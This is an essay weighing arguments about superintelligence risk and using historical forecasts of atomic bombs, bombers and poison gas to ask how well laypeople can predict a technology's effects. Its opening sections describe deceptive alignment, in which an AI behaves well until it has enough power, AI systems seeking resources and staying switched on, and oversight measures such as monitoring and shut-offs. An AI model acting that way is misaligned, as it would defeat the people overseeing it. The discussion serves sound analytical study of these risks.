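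An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly asks why it matters that AI is better than most people at most things if it has no volition and cannot notice a problem and want to solve it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, answers that people will give computers goals by default. Bostrom argues that the exact goal may not matter much. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for a very wide range of goals, so systems with different goals may all have reason to seek them. He calls this *instrumental convergence*.

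These replies make it plausible that a capable AI will have an aim and a reason to gather resources. But car salesmen also have a reason to want more money, and very few of them rob banks. The replies don't show that an AI's reason to gather resources will outweigh everything else it has learned.

To fill the gap, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how AI is made. They say that developers "grow" these systems through training and have limited ability to predict or control how the systems will behave. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. They write that this is bad if its builders intended it, and bad in a different way if the builders were aiming for something else and got this by accident. The premise about aims therefore gets much of its support from how AI is made, which the rest of the argument doesn't depend on. Outsiders can learn something about aims by watching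 how systems behave in tests, but good behaviour in a test may not continue once a system has real power.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a system with a dangerous aim would gain enough power to achieve it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they discuss a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to make them. They reply that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations, they argue, give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones.

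That would catch a system that hid its aims badly. It might not catch one that behaved well only until it had enough power to do otherwise, which is known as *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects that the least careful organisations will set the pace. In its account, the update that led Grok to call itself MechaHitler was released untested, and after a brief shutdown millions of people went back to asking Grok for facts.

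### A less predictable game

Chess is also unusually tidy, with fixed rules and a board that both players can see. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that parts of the real world limit what any intelligence can predict. Their main examples are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

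Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Instruments a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by about ten days, and instruments a million times more precise by about twenty. Atomic-scale uncertainty eventually stops the improvement, however clever the forecaster. Heninger and Johnson note that individual neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows how much this makes people's behaviour unpredictable, but if it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

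Readers replied under the essay that a capable agent doesn't have to predict everything. People cope with unpredictable weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it. Another reader pointed out that being far better than humans doesn't require omniscience. Ten trillion smart people thinking at a hundred times normal speed would still be bad at forecasting next month's weather, but they would be a formidable opponent.

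These replies are right about the general point, but someone who steers a chaotic system has to keep watching and correcting it, and loses control if cut off. An AI that needed constant contact with the people it was manipulating would be easier to notice and interrupt than one that could set events going and wait.

Chance also reduces the more skilled side's advantage without removing it. Suppose luck matters so much that the better side wins only 55 percent of contests. If everything depends on one contest, the weaker side has a 45 percent chance. If the winner is whoever takes most of 101 independent contests, the better side wins about 84 percent of the time. Unpredictability is therefore a better defence against a single gamble than against a slow accumulation of money and influence.

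Benthall identifies data as another limit. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, but its accuracy can't exceed that of perfect calculation, and its speed is limited by its hardware. After that it needs better data, which it has to collect from the world. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could become all-powerful just by thinking, but it is weaker when applied to an AI that millions of people already use. AI Futures Project notes that people were having a few hundred million conversations a day with ChatGPT, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to extract useful social knowledge from them.

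### Does intelligence bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is to the third step. They say that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence does not turn into power directly. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because of the knowledge and tools they have built up. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people have good ways to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs can all help, and none of them requires the AI to have good aims.

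In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power are external, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission in an argument about power, and it excludes the uses of AI that most resemble the bomb. For accidents with civilian AI, they think the better comparison is nuclear power, which had no arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

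Others have disputed the same step. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, notes that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. Dwarkesh Patel, on whose podcast Carlsmith appeared, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He points out that physicists do not run the world and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor.

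Davis's point is weaker against an AI than against an early human, because an AI trained on human writing starts out with much of the culture that made humans powerful. Patel's examples compare people with other people, whose abilities differ far less than in the first step of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls intelligence necessary but not sufficient for power, and observes that powerful people hire physicists. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business. If the AIs in those firms had aims of their own, that would be another way to reach the argument's conclusion.

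Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They make an exception for chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, and attribute this to the computer's speed. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit that chance allows in both tasks.

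AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting accuracy must have a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified exceptional forecasters and found better ways to combine their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a fixed biological limit, since better data and tools will improve human forecasts too. They think forecasting needs so little computation that a trained team with simple tools can come close to the best possible accuracy.

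*AI is Not Normal Technology* regards both predictions as already false or soon to be, and notes that sceptics about computer chess kept revising their claims. David Levy, an international master, won a bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, then predicted in 1996 that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted teams of humans and computers, but by about 2013, according to the essay, the human was contributing nothing. The history of chess proves little about politics or business, where a person may matter because they have the legal right to decide rather than because they decide well. The essay's better example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90, a gap that speed does not explain.

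Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict a technology's social effects from its capabilities, because those effects depend on how people use it. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at AI Futures Project, who in 2021 predicted in detail how AI would develop up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", and say he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He is only one forecaster, but he knew the technology well.

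## Past technologies or the case itself: a dispute over what to reason from

Kokotajlo's forecast drew on detailed knowledge of AI. Someone without it could instead look at how earlier inventions turned out and expect AI to go the same way. In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021), a written discussion, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about how well this method works.

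### The alien's warning

Bensinger imagined an alien who tells someone in 1800 that totally new physics will let future humans build bombs powerful enough to destroy a city. The alien doesn't say how the bombs work or whether they could destroy more than a city. How likely is the first bomb to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth?

Bensinger answered that it depends on the physics. If the bomb uses a different process from gunpowder, he argued, the history of boats and buildings is almost no help in estimating its power, and even crude, uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more useful. Bensinger accepted that someone in 1800 might have found a reason to think the Earth would survive, but thought this could only have been "a suspicion, not a confident claim".

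Shah preferred to begin with past inventions. A forecaster picks a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and finds the *base rate*, how often the outcome occurred among them. If one technology in twenty made a sudden, enormous jump (an illustrative figure), the person in 1800 should start at 5 percent and change that estimate only on learning something specific about the bomb. Shah compared this with a randomly generated claim that Alice, an American about whom we know nothing else, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't, so we should give the claim a probability below 10 percent. Learning that Alice loves Halloween would raise it a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year would raise it a lot.

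Suppose the record contains 1,000 technologies, of which 50 made a huge jump, and that 40 of those 50 relied on new physics, compared with 38 of the other 950. Someone who learns that a new technology relies on new physics can then look only at those 78 cases. Since 40 of them made a huge jump, the estimated chance that the new one will do so rises from 5 percent to 51 percent. Now suppose that half of the technologies that jumped and half of those that didn't had received excited newspaper coverage. Learning that a new technology has received such coverage leaves 25 jumps among 500 cases, so the estimate stays at 5 percent.

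Shah agreed that "totally new physics" was the kind of detail that should change the estimate, and that it made reference classes harder to use. But he saw no such detail in the case of AI, so the two disagreed more about AI than about the bomb. Nobody expects anything special to happen when bridges first exceed ten metres, and he saw no reason to treat the arrival of human-level intelligence differently.

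Bensinger thought the detail that mattered was the existence of humans. People can do biochemistry and particle physics, though the environment they evolved in required neither. He used *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can extend its abilities in this way. General intelligence has already taken over the world once, so he thought the record of steam engines and telescopes should count for very little. Someone who relied on that record would be like a customer in a bookshop who doubts that the shop has a certain book because most shops don't sell books.

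The bookshop comparison works if AGI is a new kind of thing. Shah suspected that it would be ordinary AI made larger. A layperson who wants to know which view is right has to ask people who understand how AI works.

The bomb example also conflates a sudden jump in explosive power with the destruction of the Earth. A bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than anything before it and still leave the Earth intact, so the base rate for such jumps can't be used as the base rate for destroying planets. Shah noticed this too, and wondered whether he had lost the point of the analogy. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They ruled it out by calculating that the hot air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. A base rate of 5 percent would have been no use to them, since nobody should run a test with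 that high a chance of ending the world.

### What each view allows a layperson

If Bensinger is right, someone who doesn't know the mechanism should be very uncertain about how powerful a new technology will be. This rules out both confident reassurance and confident alarm. Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave a sudden breakthrough in AI a 25 percent chance. He was puzzled by the view that the chance is only about 5 percent because AI research is a fairly efficient market.

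Bensinger is uncertain about what the technology will be able to do, not about what will follow once it can do it. The alien reveals that the technology can destroy a city, and Bensinger asks whether it can destroy the Earth. Brodie's arithmetic about 500 bombers would have been just as sound if bigger bombs had turned out to be impossible. Laypeople can therefore accept everything Bensinger says and still reason about effects, as long as they make their conclusions conditional on AI having the capability in question.

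If Shah is right, laypeople can also put a rough probability on the "if". To do that, they have to choose a reference class, and the probability they get depends heavily on that choice.

### Choosing the reference class

The forecaster Nuño Sempere had already tried to measure the base rate that Shah made up. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) judged whether each of 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, had ever made a sudden leap. He counted 12 big leaps, including radar, aluminium and the atomic bomb, which gives a base rate of 24 percent, nearly five times Shah's figure.

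Shah replied that 24 percent was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that other facts about AI would take his estimate far below 5 percent if he ignored the possibility that he was wrong. Another reader pointed out that the argument about AI concerns a jump at the moment AI reaches human level, not at any time since the 1950s. Restricting the period can make the probability much lower. If a technology has a 24 percent chance of one big jump during a century, and the jump is equally likely to come in any decade, the chance for a given decade is 2.4 percent.

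Some of the 12 cases are also doubtful. Sempere listed the transistor because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. Shah answered that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that its advantages took decades of work to appear. A reader added that computation per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

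*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a more quantitative approach by the research group AI Impacts. Its researchers searched 37 technological trends for *discontinuities*, sudden jumps far above the earlier trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that clearly jumped more than a hundred years ahead, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. These counts cannot yield a base rate, because the researchers sought out jumps and paid people to send them examples.

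The result can also depend on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. One of the ten events is the launch of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship, in 1858. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the ship was around 400 years ahead of the earlier trend if ship size had been growing at a constant percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if that rate had been rising.

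Others in the 2021 discussion proposed different classes. Yudkowsky grouped AGI with natural selection and human beings, though he admitted that this set was too small and varied to yield a proper base rate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, thought that the many existing measures of AI progress offered a much closer comparison, though none of them covers an AI that can do everything a human scientist can.

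The two Mustangs raised the same problem. A base rate is informative only if the features that define the class are related to the outcome, and a layperson may not know which features are. They can at least choose several classes before looking at the numbers. If the base rates range from 2 percent to 24 percent, reporting only one would be misleading.

Richard Ngo, another participant, suggested that we can also learn from history about the people who invent and forecast things. For example, great leaps of insight are rare, and people may tend to exaggerate how different a new technology is from an old one. Bensinger replied that neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the yield of a nuclear bomb. That is true, but they could help someone estimate how soon a technology will arrive and how many people it takes to build it, and Orwell's predictions depended on questions like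 these.

### How large the nuclear jump was

Explosive power for a given weight jumped in 1945. Around the year 800, gunpowder had about half the power of TNT, and by 1942 the best chemical explosive had about 1.8 times the power of TNT, roughly one doubling every 620 years. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT, which added about eleven more doublings. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the old pace, and at more than 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend. The thousand years in an earlier AI Impacts essay is the progress per year if the jump is spread over the seven years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

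The first atomic bombs may not have improved explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The same energy from one of the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800 to manufacture, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. The evidence is thin, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but these figures don't show a sudden improvement.

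Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, counted deaths instead of tons. By his rough estimate, the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, and by 1950 atomic bombs were ten times cheaper. A reader objected to measuring cost at all and proposed measuring the time it takes to destroy a target, arguing that this is closer to what matters in a war. Brodie had made a similar comparison between one flight and 500.

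Depending on the measure, the bomb was therefore either a sudden advance of 7,000 years or no advance at all. The right measure depends on the effect one wants to predict. For example, someone in 1946 who looked only at dollars per ton would have missed what mattered to people living in cities.

The size of the jump has a physical explanation. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares how much energy different materials store. Compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram. Tritium, the weakest nuclear source, holds about 580,000, and nothing on the list lies in between. A new principle doesn't always produce a jump, since the first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster. But a nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of material, the *critical mass*, to explode at all, so Grace thought that feeble early versions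 were basically impossible. A reader corrected her by pointing out that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. That weapon was still far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive, so the explanation largely holds.

Even Christiano thinks the case for a sudden jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. Someone who expects gradual progress elsewhere can treat the bomb as an exception that physics explains, and ask whether there is a similar reason to expect a jump in AI.

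AI Impacts sees no obvious one, so it warns against expecting AI to arrive suddenly because the bomb did. Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear explosion to describe a different kind of suddenness. If people keep adding uranium to a pile, little happens until it reaches critical mass, and then the chain reaction runs much faster than anyone can respond. AI might similarly improve slowly until it can improve itself, and then very fast. But a chain reaction inside one pile doesn't explain why explosives as a whole improved so much in 1945, since older explosives used chain reactions too. The improvement came from switching to a far more concentrated source of energy.

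A reader of the 2021 discussion suggested that inventions start out powerful when the theory comes first. Physicists had the theory of the atomic bomb before they built one, so on this view the first bombs came close to the best possible. Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory, and early engines were very inefficient. By this rule AI looks more like steam, since its developers often can't explain why their methods work. But the rule is doubtful even for bombs. AI Impacts notes that by 1960 the best bomb was 5 million times as powerful as its weight in TNT, about a thousand times the 1945 ratio, partly because designers had added fusion.

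### Is AI progress smooth or sudden?

Evidence from 2026 bears on both kinds of suddenness. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, Google DeepMind looked for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans remained involved.

A simple model shows what this finding can rule out. Suppose each unit of progress that people make lets AI add a further fraction *k* of a unit, that addition lets AI add *k* times as much again, and so on. The total is then:

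progress = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.1, AI speeds progress up by 11 percent, which would be hard to notice. At 0.5 progress is twice as fast, at 0.9 it is ten times as fast, and at 1 it runs away. Neutrons in a pile of uranium follow the same formula, and the physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 used the rising neutron count to predict when it would become critical. So Google's finding is good evidence that its research was not close to running away in October 2026. It is much weaker evidence about later years, because a new method could raise *k* in one large step with little warning.

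The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a month later. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This need not contradict the earlier report. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more AI help just to keep its usual pace.

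Scores on a single test can change far more abruptly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the example of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. The best models could barely beat it in spring 2026, but half a year later they won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

This doesn't show that the underlying ability jumped. Test designers often model the chance of success like this:

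P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a model starts 3 points below the difficulty of the game, and its ability rises by exactly 0.9 points a month. It would win this share of its runs:

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs won | 5% | 23% | 65% | 92% |

That fits what happened in *Slay the Spire*, even though the progress behind it is perfectly steady. A real jump in ability could have produced the same rise, so the results at the start and the end don't show which happened. They do show that by October 2026 the best models usually won a game they had struggled to beat six months earlier.

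An index that combines many tests has the opposite weakness, since averaging can hide a leap in one important skill. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

So far, at least at Google, this fits Shah's picture of AI better than it fits a sudden arrival from nowhere. It cannot settle Bensinger's question, because he was asking about a kind of AI that might not resemble today's systems. Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose an employer will use the model in the table only once it succeeds at least 60 percent of the time. The model's ability rises by the same amount every month, but the employer has no use for it during the first three months and starts using it in the fourth.

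## Forecasts made before 1945: atomic weapons, bombers and gas

More than thirty years before anyone built an atomic weapon, people were predicting what such weapons would do to the world. Their forecasts are a harder test of inference from capability than most of what people wrote after Hiroshima, because the forecasters had no finished weapon to look at. In the same years, others predicted what bombers and poison gas would do to cities, and some of the most confident were badly wrong.

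### Wells and the cheap bomb

In *The World Set Free*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1914) imagined a war in 1956 in which airmen drop atomic bombs by hand on Paris and Berlin. He took much of his science from *The Interpretation of Radium*, by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and acknowledged it in the dedication. Scientists already knew that uranium holds an enormous amount of energy and releases it very slowly. Nobody knew how to speed up the release, but Wells assumed that somebody would find out.

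His bomb is a black sphere two feet across, containing an invented element called Carolinum. The airman bites a small stud to let air in, then heaves the bomb over the side. Carolinum has a half-life of 17 days, so it gives out half its energy in the first 17 days, half of what remains in the next 17, and so on. The bomb melts into the ground and becomes a small volcano, which may erupt for weeks, months or years. A real atomic bomb, by contrast, releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second.

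Wells's argument about war does not depend on these details. He wrote that people controlled more and more energy, so they could strike ever harder blows, but they had become no better at escaping them. He concluded that armour and fortifications were bound to fail. Brodie made a similar case in 1946, with figures for aircraft and cities. Wells also expected the bombs to leave the battlefields radioactive long after the war. He could foresee this because he knew that the bomb ran on radioactivity, which someone told only about its power would not have known.

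Wells was wrong about the price. He thought a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, and that any small group of malcontents would be able to use it. Atomic energy is so cheap in the novel that a car runs thirty-seven miles for a penny. Orwell reached the opposite conclusion in 1945, when he could consider what the bombs had actually cost. Wells's forecast depended on how hard the material would be to make, which he could not infer from the amount of energy in uranium.

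After the war in the novel, the world's rulers meet in the Swiss hills and agree to end sovereign states. This political forecast needed a further premise, which Wells described in a 1921 preface as "a sort of epidemic of sanity". He admitted that the real leaders had produced only a feeble League of Nations. He still believed that independent states could not continue without disaster, though they have now lived with nuclear weapons for more than eighty years. He may have been right about the danger, but rulers in danger will not necessarily give up power.

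In Wells's novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard had read the novel in 1932, and it may have helped prompt his idea, but Wells had no evidence for choosing that year. Wells acknowledged in 1921 that the misses in the story "far outnumber the hits".

### Heinlein and the dust

By 1941 physicists had discovered fission, and journalists were writing openly about uranium. That May, Robert Heinlein, a former naval officer who wrote for science fiction magazines, published the story *Solution Unsatisfactory*. In it, American scientists give up on a uranium bomb in 1944 because they see not even a remote prospect of making one work. They turn instead to a radioactive dust that came out of medical research. The United States gives some to Britain, British aircraft scatter it over Berlin, and everyone in the city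 dies.

Heinlein's characters work out the consequences from a few facts about the dust. It has no antidote, nobody can clean it up, and any aircraft can deliver it. Any modern radiation laboratory with a little uranium ore could make it, and every such laboratory would learn from the news of Berlin that it could be made. Colonel Manning, who runs the project, compares the world to a room full of men with loaded pistols. None of them can leave, and each stays alive only as long as all the others wish him well.

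Manning's advisers think a rival would need six weeks to find the method and another six to make enough dust for a serious attack. The United States has at most ninety days, so it orders every other country to surrender its aircraft. The Eurasian Union, Heinlein's version of the Soviet Union, attacks instead, and more than 800,000 people die in Manhattan alone. The United States wins, and an international commission takes control of the dust and the world's aircraft. When a new president tries to dismiss him, Manning threatens Washington with the commission's bombers and becomes dictator of the world.

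The first half of this forecast was largely accurate. The United States had a short monopoly on atomic weapons, an arms race followed, and governments argued about international control. But the monopoly lasted four years, about sixteen times as long as Heinlein's ninety days. The Soviet Union did not attack when it ended, and nobody became dictator of the world.

Some of the difference arises because Heinlein's dust needs only a laboratory, whereas the real bomb needed some of the largest factories in the world. A government has a strong reason to act before it has thought if its rivals are ninety days from having the weapon, but it has time to do something else if they are four years away. The rest comes from what Heinlein assumed about governments. His plot requires the Americans to demand immediate disarmament and the Eurasian Union to prefer a desperate attack to giving in.

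Heinlein's editor, John W. Campbell, suggested the dust scenario to him, according to a summary of their letters that a reader named Bill Higgins posted in a comment on *Death dust, 1941*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014). In November 1940 Campbell proposed a story in which Germany and Britain dust each other's cities and Communists use the dust in the depression that follows the war. By 1947 people can no longer live in big cities, and civilisation is starting to collapse. Heinlein kept the weapon and, in his own words, turned the idea "upside down, inside out". The two men agreed on what the weapon could do, but Campbell's story led to general collapse and Heinlein's to a world police force because they made different guesses about who would use it and when.

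The letters also weaken the claim that Heinlein worked without technical knowledge. Campbell had a physics degree, and in January 1940 he told Heinlein that he had spent half a day at Columbia University talking to nuclear researchers. Heinlein replied that he had been hearing about fission from his friend Robert Cornog, who worked on cyclotrons (particle accelerators) at Berkeley. In another letter, published by Baen, Heinlein wrote that he had meant to have a friend in the Berkeley laboratory check an earlier story about a uranium power plant. The Heinlein Society calls Cornog's influence on the stories significant but warns against overstating it.

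This makes Heinlein a poor example of a layperson reasoning alone, but he fits the weaker claim that laypeople can learn what a weapon does from specialists and then think about the politics for themselves. Despite his contacts, he dismissed the uranium bomb, which the United States used about a year after the scientists in his story gave up on it. A man who built cyclotrons is also unlikely to have taught him how a cabinet would argue about disarmament.

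Outsiders could learn a good deal by reading and asking. In July 1941 Campbell wrote a popular magazine article on "death dust". Wellerstein finds that Campbell understood the importance of uranium-235, separating it from ordinary uranium and obtaining ore, but hardly seems to have understood fission bombs. In March 1944 Campbell published *Deadline*, a story by Cleve Cartmill that described a uranium-235 bomb. Security agents visited both men because the bomb in the story resembled the one being built at Los Alamos, according to *The Triumph of Prophecy* (Berger, 1976).

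The agents found no leak. Hackaday's *Predicting The A-Bomb* says that Campbell had supplied the physics from public information and that the bomb in the story probably wouldn't have worked. One of Cartmill's characters says that a pound of uranium-235 releases as much energy as 50,000 tons of TNT. That is about six times too high, but the error would have made little difference to anyone using the figure to reason about war.

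### What the specialists expected

The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, started from the physics and worked out the consequences. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that a uranium bomb could equal 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They added that wind would carry radioactive material for miles and kill people there too. Earlier arguments had seemed to rule such a bomb out, and Frisch and Peierls showed what those arguments had overlooked, which no layperson could have done.

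Although Frisch and Peierls said they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, they argued that if Germany had the bomb, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They concluded that Britain should start making one even if it never meant to attack with it. This was a description of deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation), written more than five years before Hiroshima. They needed physics to establish that shelters would fail, but the step from there to a counter-threat required only some idea of how threatened governments behave.

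Frisch and Peierls also overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235, as Reed (2025) explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, and so put the critical mass at about 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, nearly 77 times as much. Their conclusions about shelters and counter-threats still hold, because a bomb that needs more uranium can still destroy a city.

Frisch and Peierls underestimated the work of producing the uranium. They thought that a plant could be small enough to escape notice and that separation would take several months in the best case. Those were sensible guesses for a pound of uranium, but a bomb needed about a hundred pounds. According to Wellerstein, the American project eventually took the labour of nearly 1 percent of the civilian workforce. Frisch and Peierls had named the critical size as their one real uncertainty and warned that a larger figure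 would make the work harder. They also suggested that the likely civilian deaths might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use, but in July 1943 British bombers set Hamburg on fire and killed tens of thousands of civilians.

In April 1941 James Conant, the chemist who later helped to run the American project, wrote to Vannevar Bush that the existing work on uranium was probably all that the prospects justified. In the note, which Wellerstein quotes, Conant added that any result must be a long way off and that he would hate to see too many able people committed to uranium. Wellerstein thinks this was a sober judgement. Nobody in the United States had yet built a reactor or enriched any uranium, and a half-finished atomic bomb, unlike half-finished radar, is no use in a war.

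Conant did not have the case that British scientists made that summer after they took up the memorandum, and he did not foresee how much money and labour the government would commit. His forecast was fairly good on timing, since the first test came more than four years after his note, when Germany had already surrendered.

Admiral Leahy, who said the bomb would never go off, had less excuse. Nielsen notes that he had wide experience of the navy's weapons. But those weapons all got their energy from chemical reactions, and his reasoning depended on a nuclear bomb doing the same. He was like someone judging the price of a Mustang from its colour. He knew plenty of weapons, but none had the energy source that determined whether the bomb would work.

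Leahy and Conant were forecasting whether and when the United States would have a working bomb, and neither claimed that it would make little difference. Bush, who received Conant's note, had already said he hoped nobody would ever succeed in tapping atomic power because it would be "a hell of a thing for civilization". His view of the consequences was close to that of Wells, who had no scientific project or budget to protect.

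### Bombers and gas

When Manning explains the dust to the American cabinet, the Secretary of the Navy objects that people had expected poison gas, tanks, aeroplanes and even firearms to make war too horrible to fight. Manning replies that, unlike those weapons, the dust cannot be defended against. His reply is fair, but the Secretary is right that earlier forecasts of this kind had failed, and in Britain the failed forecasts were recent.

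The soldier and tank theorist J. F. C. Fuller wrote in 1923 that air attack would turn London into "one vast raving Bedlam". In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". By 1937 British defence planners expected a German bombing campaign to kill 600,000 people in sixty days and injure another 1.2 million. A group of psychiatrists warned the government in 1938 to expect three or four million cases of panic and other mental breakdown in the first six months.

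The planners' arithmetic was simple. They expected an average of 600 tons of bombs a day for sixty days, which makes 36,000 tons. From the German raids on Britain in 1917 and 1918, they estimated 50 casualties for each ton, of whom about a third would die:

36,000 × 50 = 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths

The Blitz, the main German bombing campaign against British cities, lasted about eight months from September 1940 and killed around 43,000 civilians. The planners had predicted about 600,000 deaths in two months. They had also expected large numbers of psychiatric patients, who never came.

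Baldwin's sentence was fairly accurate, at least at night, when German losses were low and most of the bombers got through. A heavy raid killed hundreds of people, occasionally more than a thousand, but most of the city went on working. The planners and Brodie both estimated destruction by multiplying the number of weapons that arrive by the damage each one does. Brodie could take the damage figure from Hiroshima, while the planners took theirs from a few small raids on people who had little shelter or warning.

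Errors in such a calculation multiply. If a forecaster's figures for the number of bombers, the bombs each one drops and the deaths per bomb are each 2.4 times too high, the predicted death toll is about fourteen times too high, even though none of the three figures looks absurd.

The forecast of collapse also depended on an assumption about how people behave under bombing, which the forecasters mostly supplied from imagination. Even a correct death toll would not have shown that Londoners would riot, go mad or force their government to surrender. The officers' and psychiatrists' expertise did not help much, because nobody had yet seen a large modern city under months of attack.

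The forecasts may have caused some of the gap by frightening people into taking precautions, which would make the forecasts look more wrong than they were. The government handed out shelters and, in September 1939, moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities. But precautions probably don't explain all of a fourteenfold error, especially as many of the evacuees had gone home before the Blitz began.

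The British government was equally sure that gas attacks would come, and by the autumn of 1938 it had distributed about 38 million gas masks. Germany had large stocks of gas and aircraft that could carry it to London, so the forecast was right about what Germany could do, but Germany never attacked a British city with gas.

The forecasters had left out what an attacker stood to gain from using gas. Britain had gas too, and in May 1942 Churchill said publicly that he would use it on German cities if Germany used it against the Russians. Masks also meant that an attacker had less to gain from gas than from explosives and fire bombs. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Forecasters needed a claim about how likely governments were to use gas, as well as knowledge of what it does to lungs. The argument about superintelligence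 likewise needs a claim about what a superintelligence would be likely to do.

### Which forecasts people remember

The record of early forecasts looks better than it was because Wells and Heinlein are still in print, while few people now read the planners' 1937 report. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website about old visions of the future, estimates that hundreds and possibly thousands of articles, books, comic strips, films and radio programmes dealt with atomic weapons in the decades before the bomb. One was *Lightning in the Night*, a 1940 magazine serial about a Nazi takeover of America with the help of atomic power.

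Suppose 500 of these works described how a war might end, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of resembling 1945 by luck. The chance of at least one doing so would be above 99 percent, so finding one such story afterwards would give us almost no evidence about whether its author had reasoned well.

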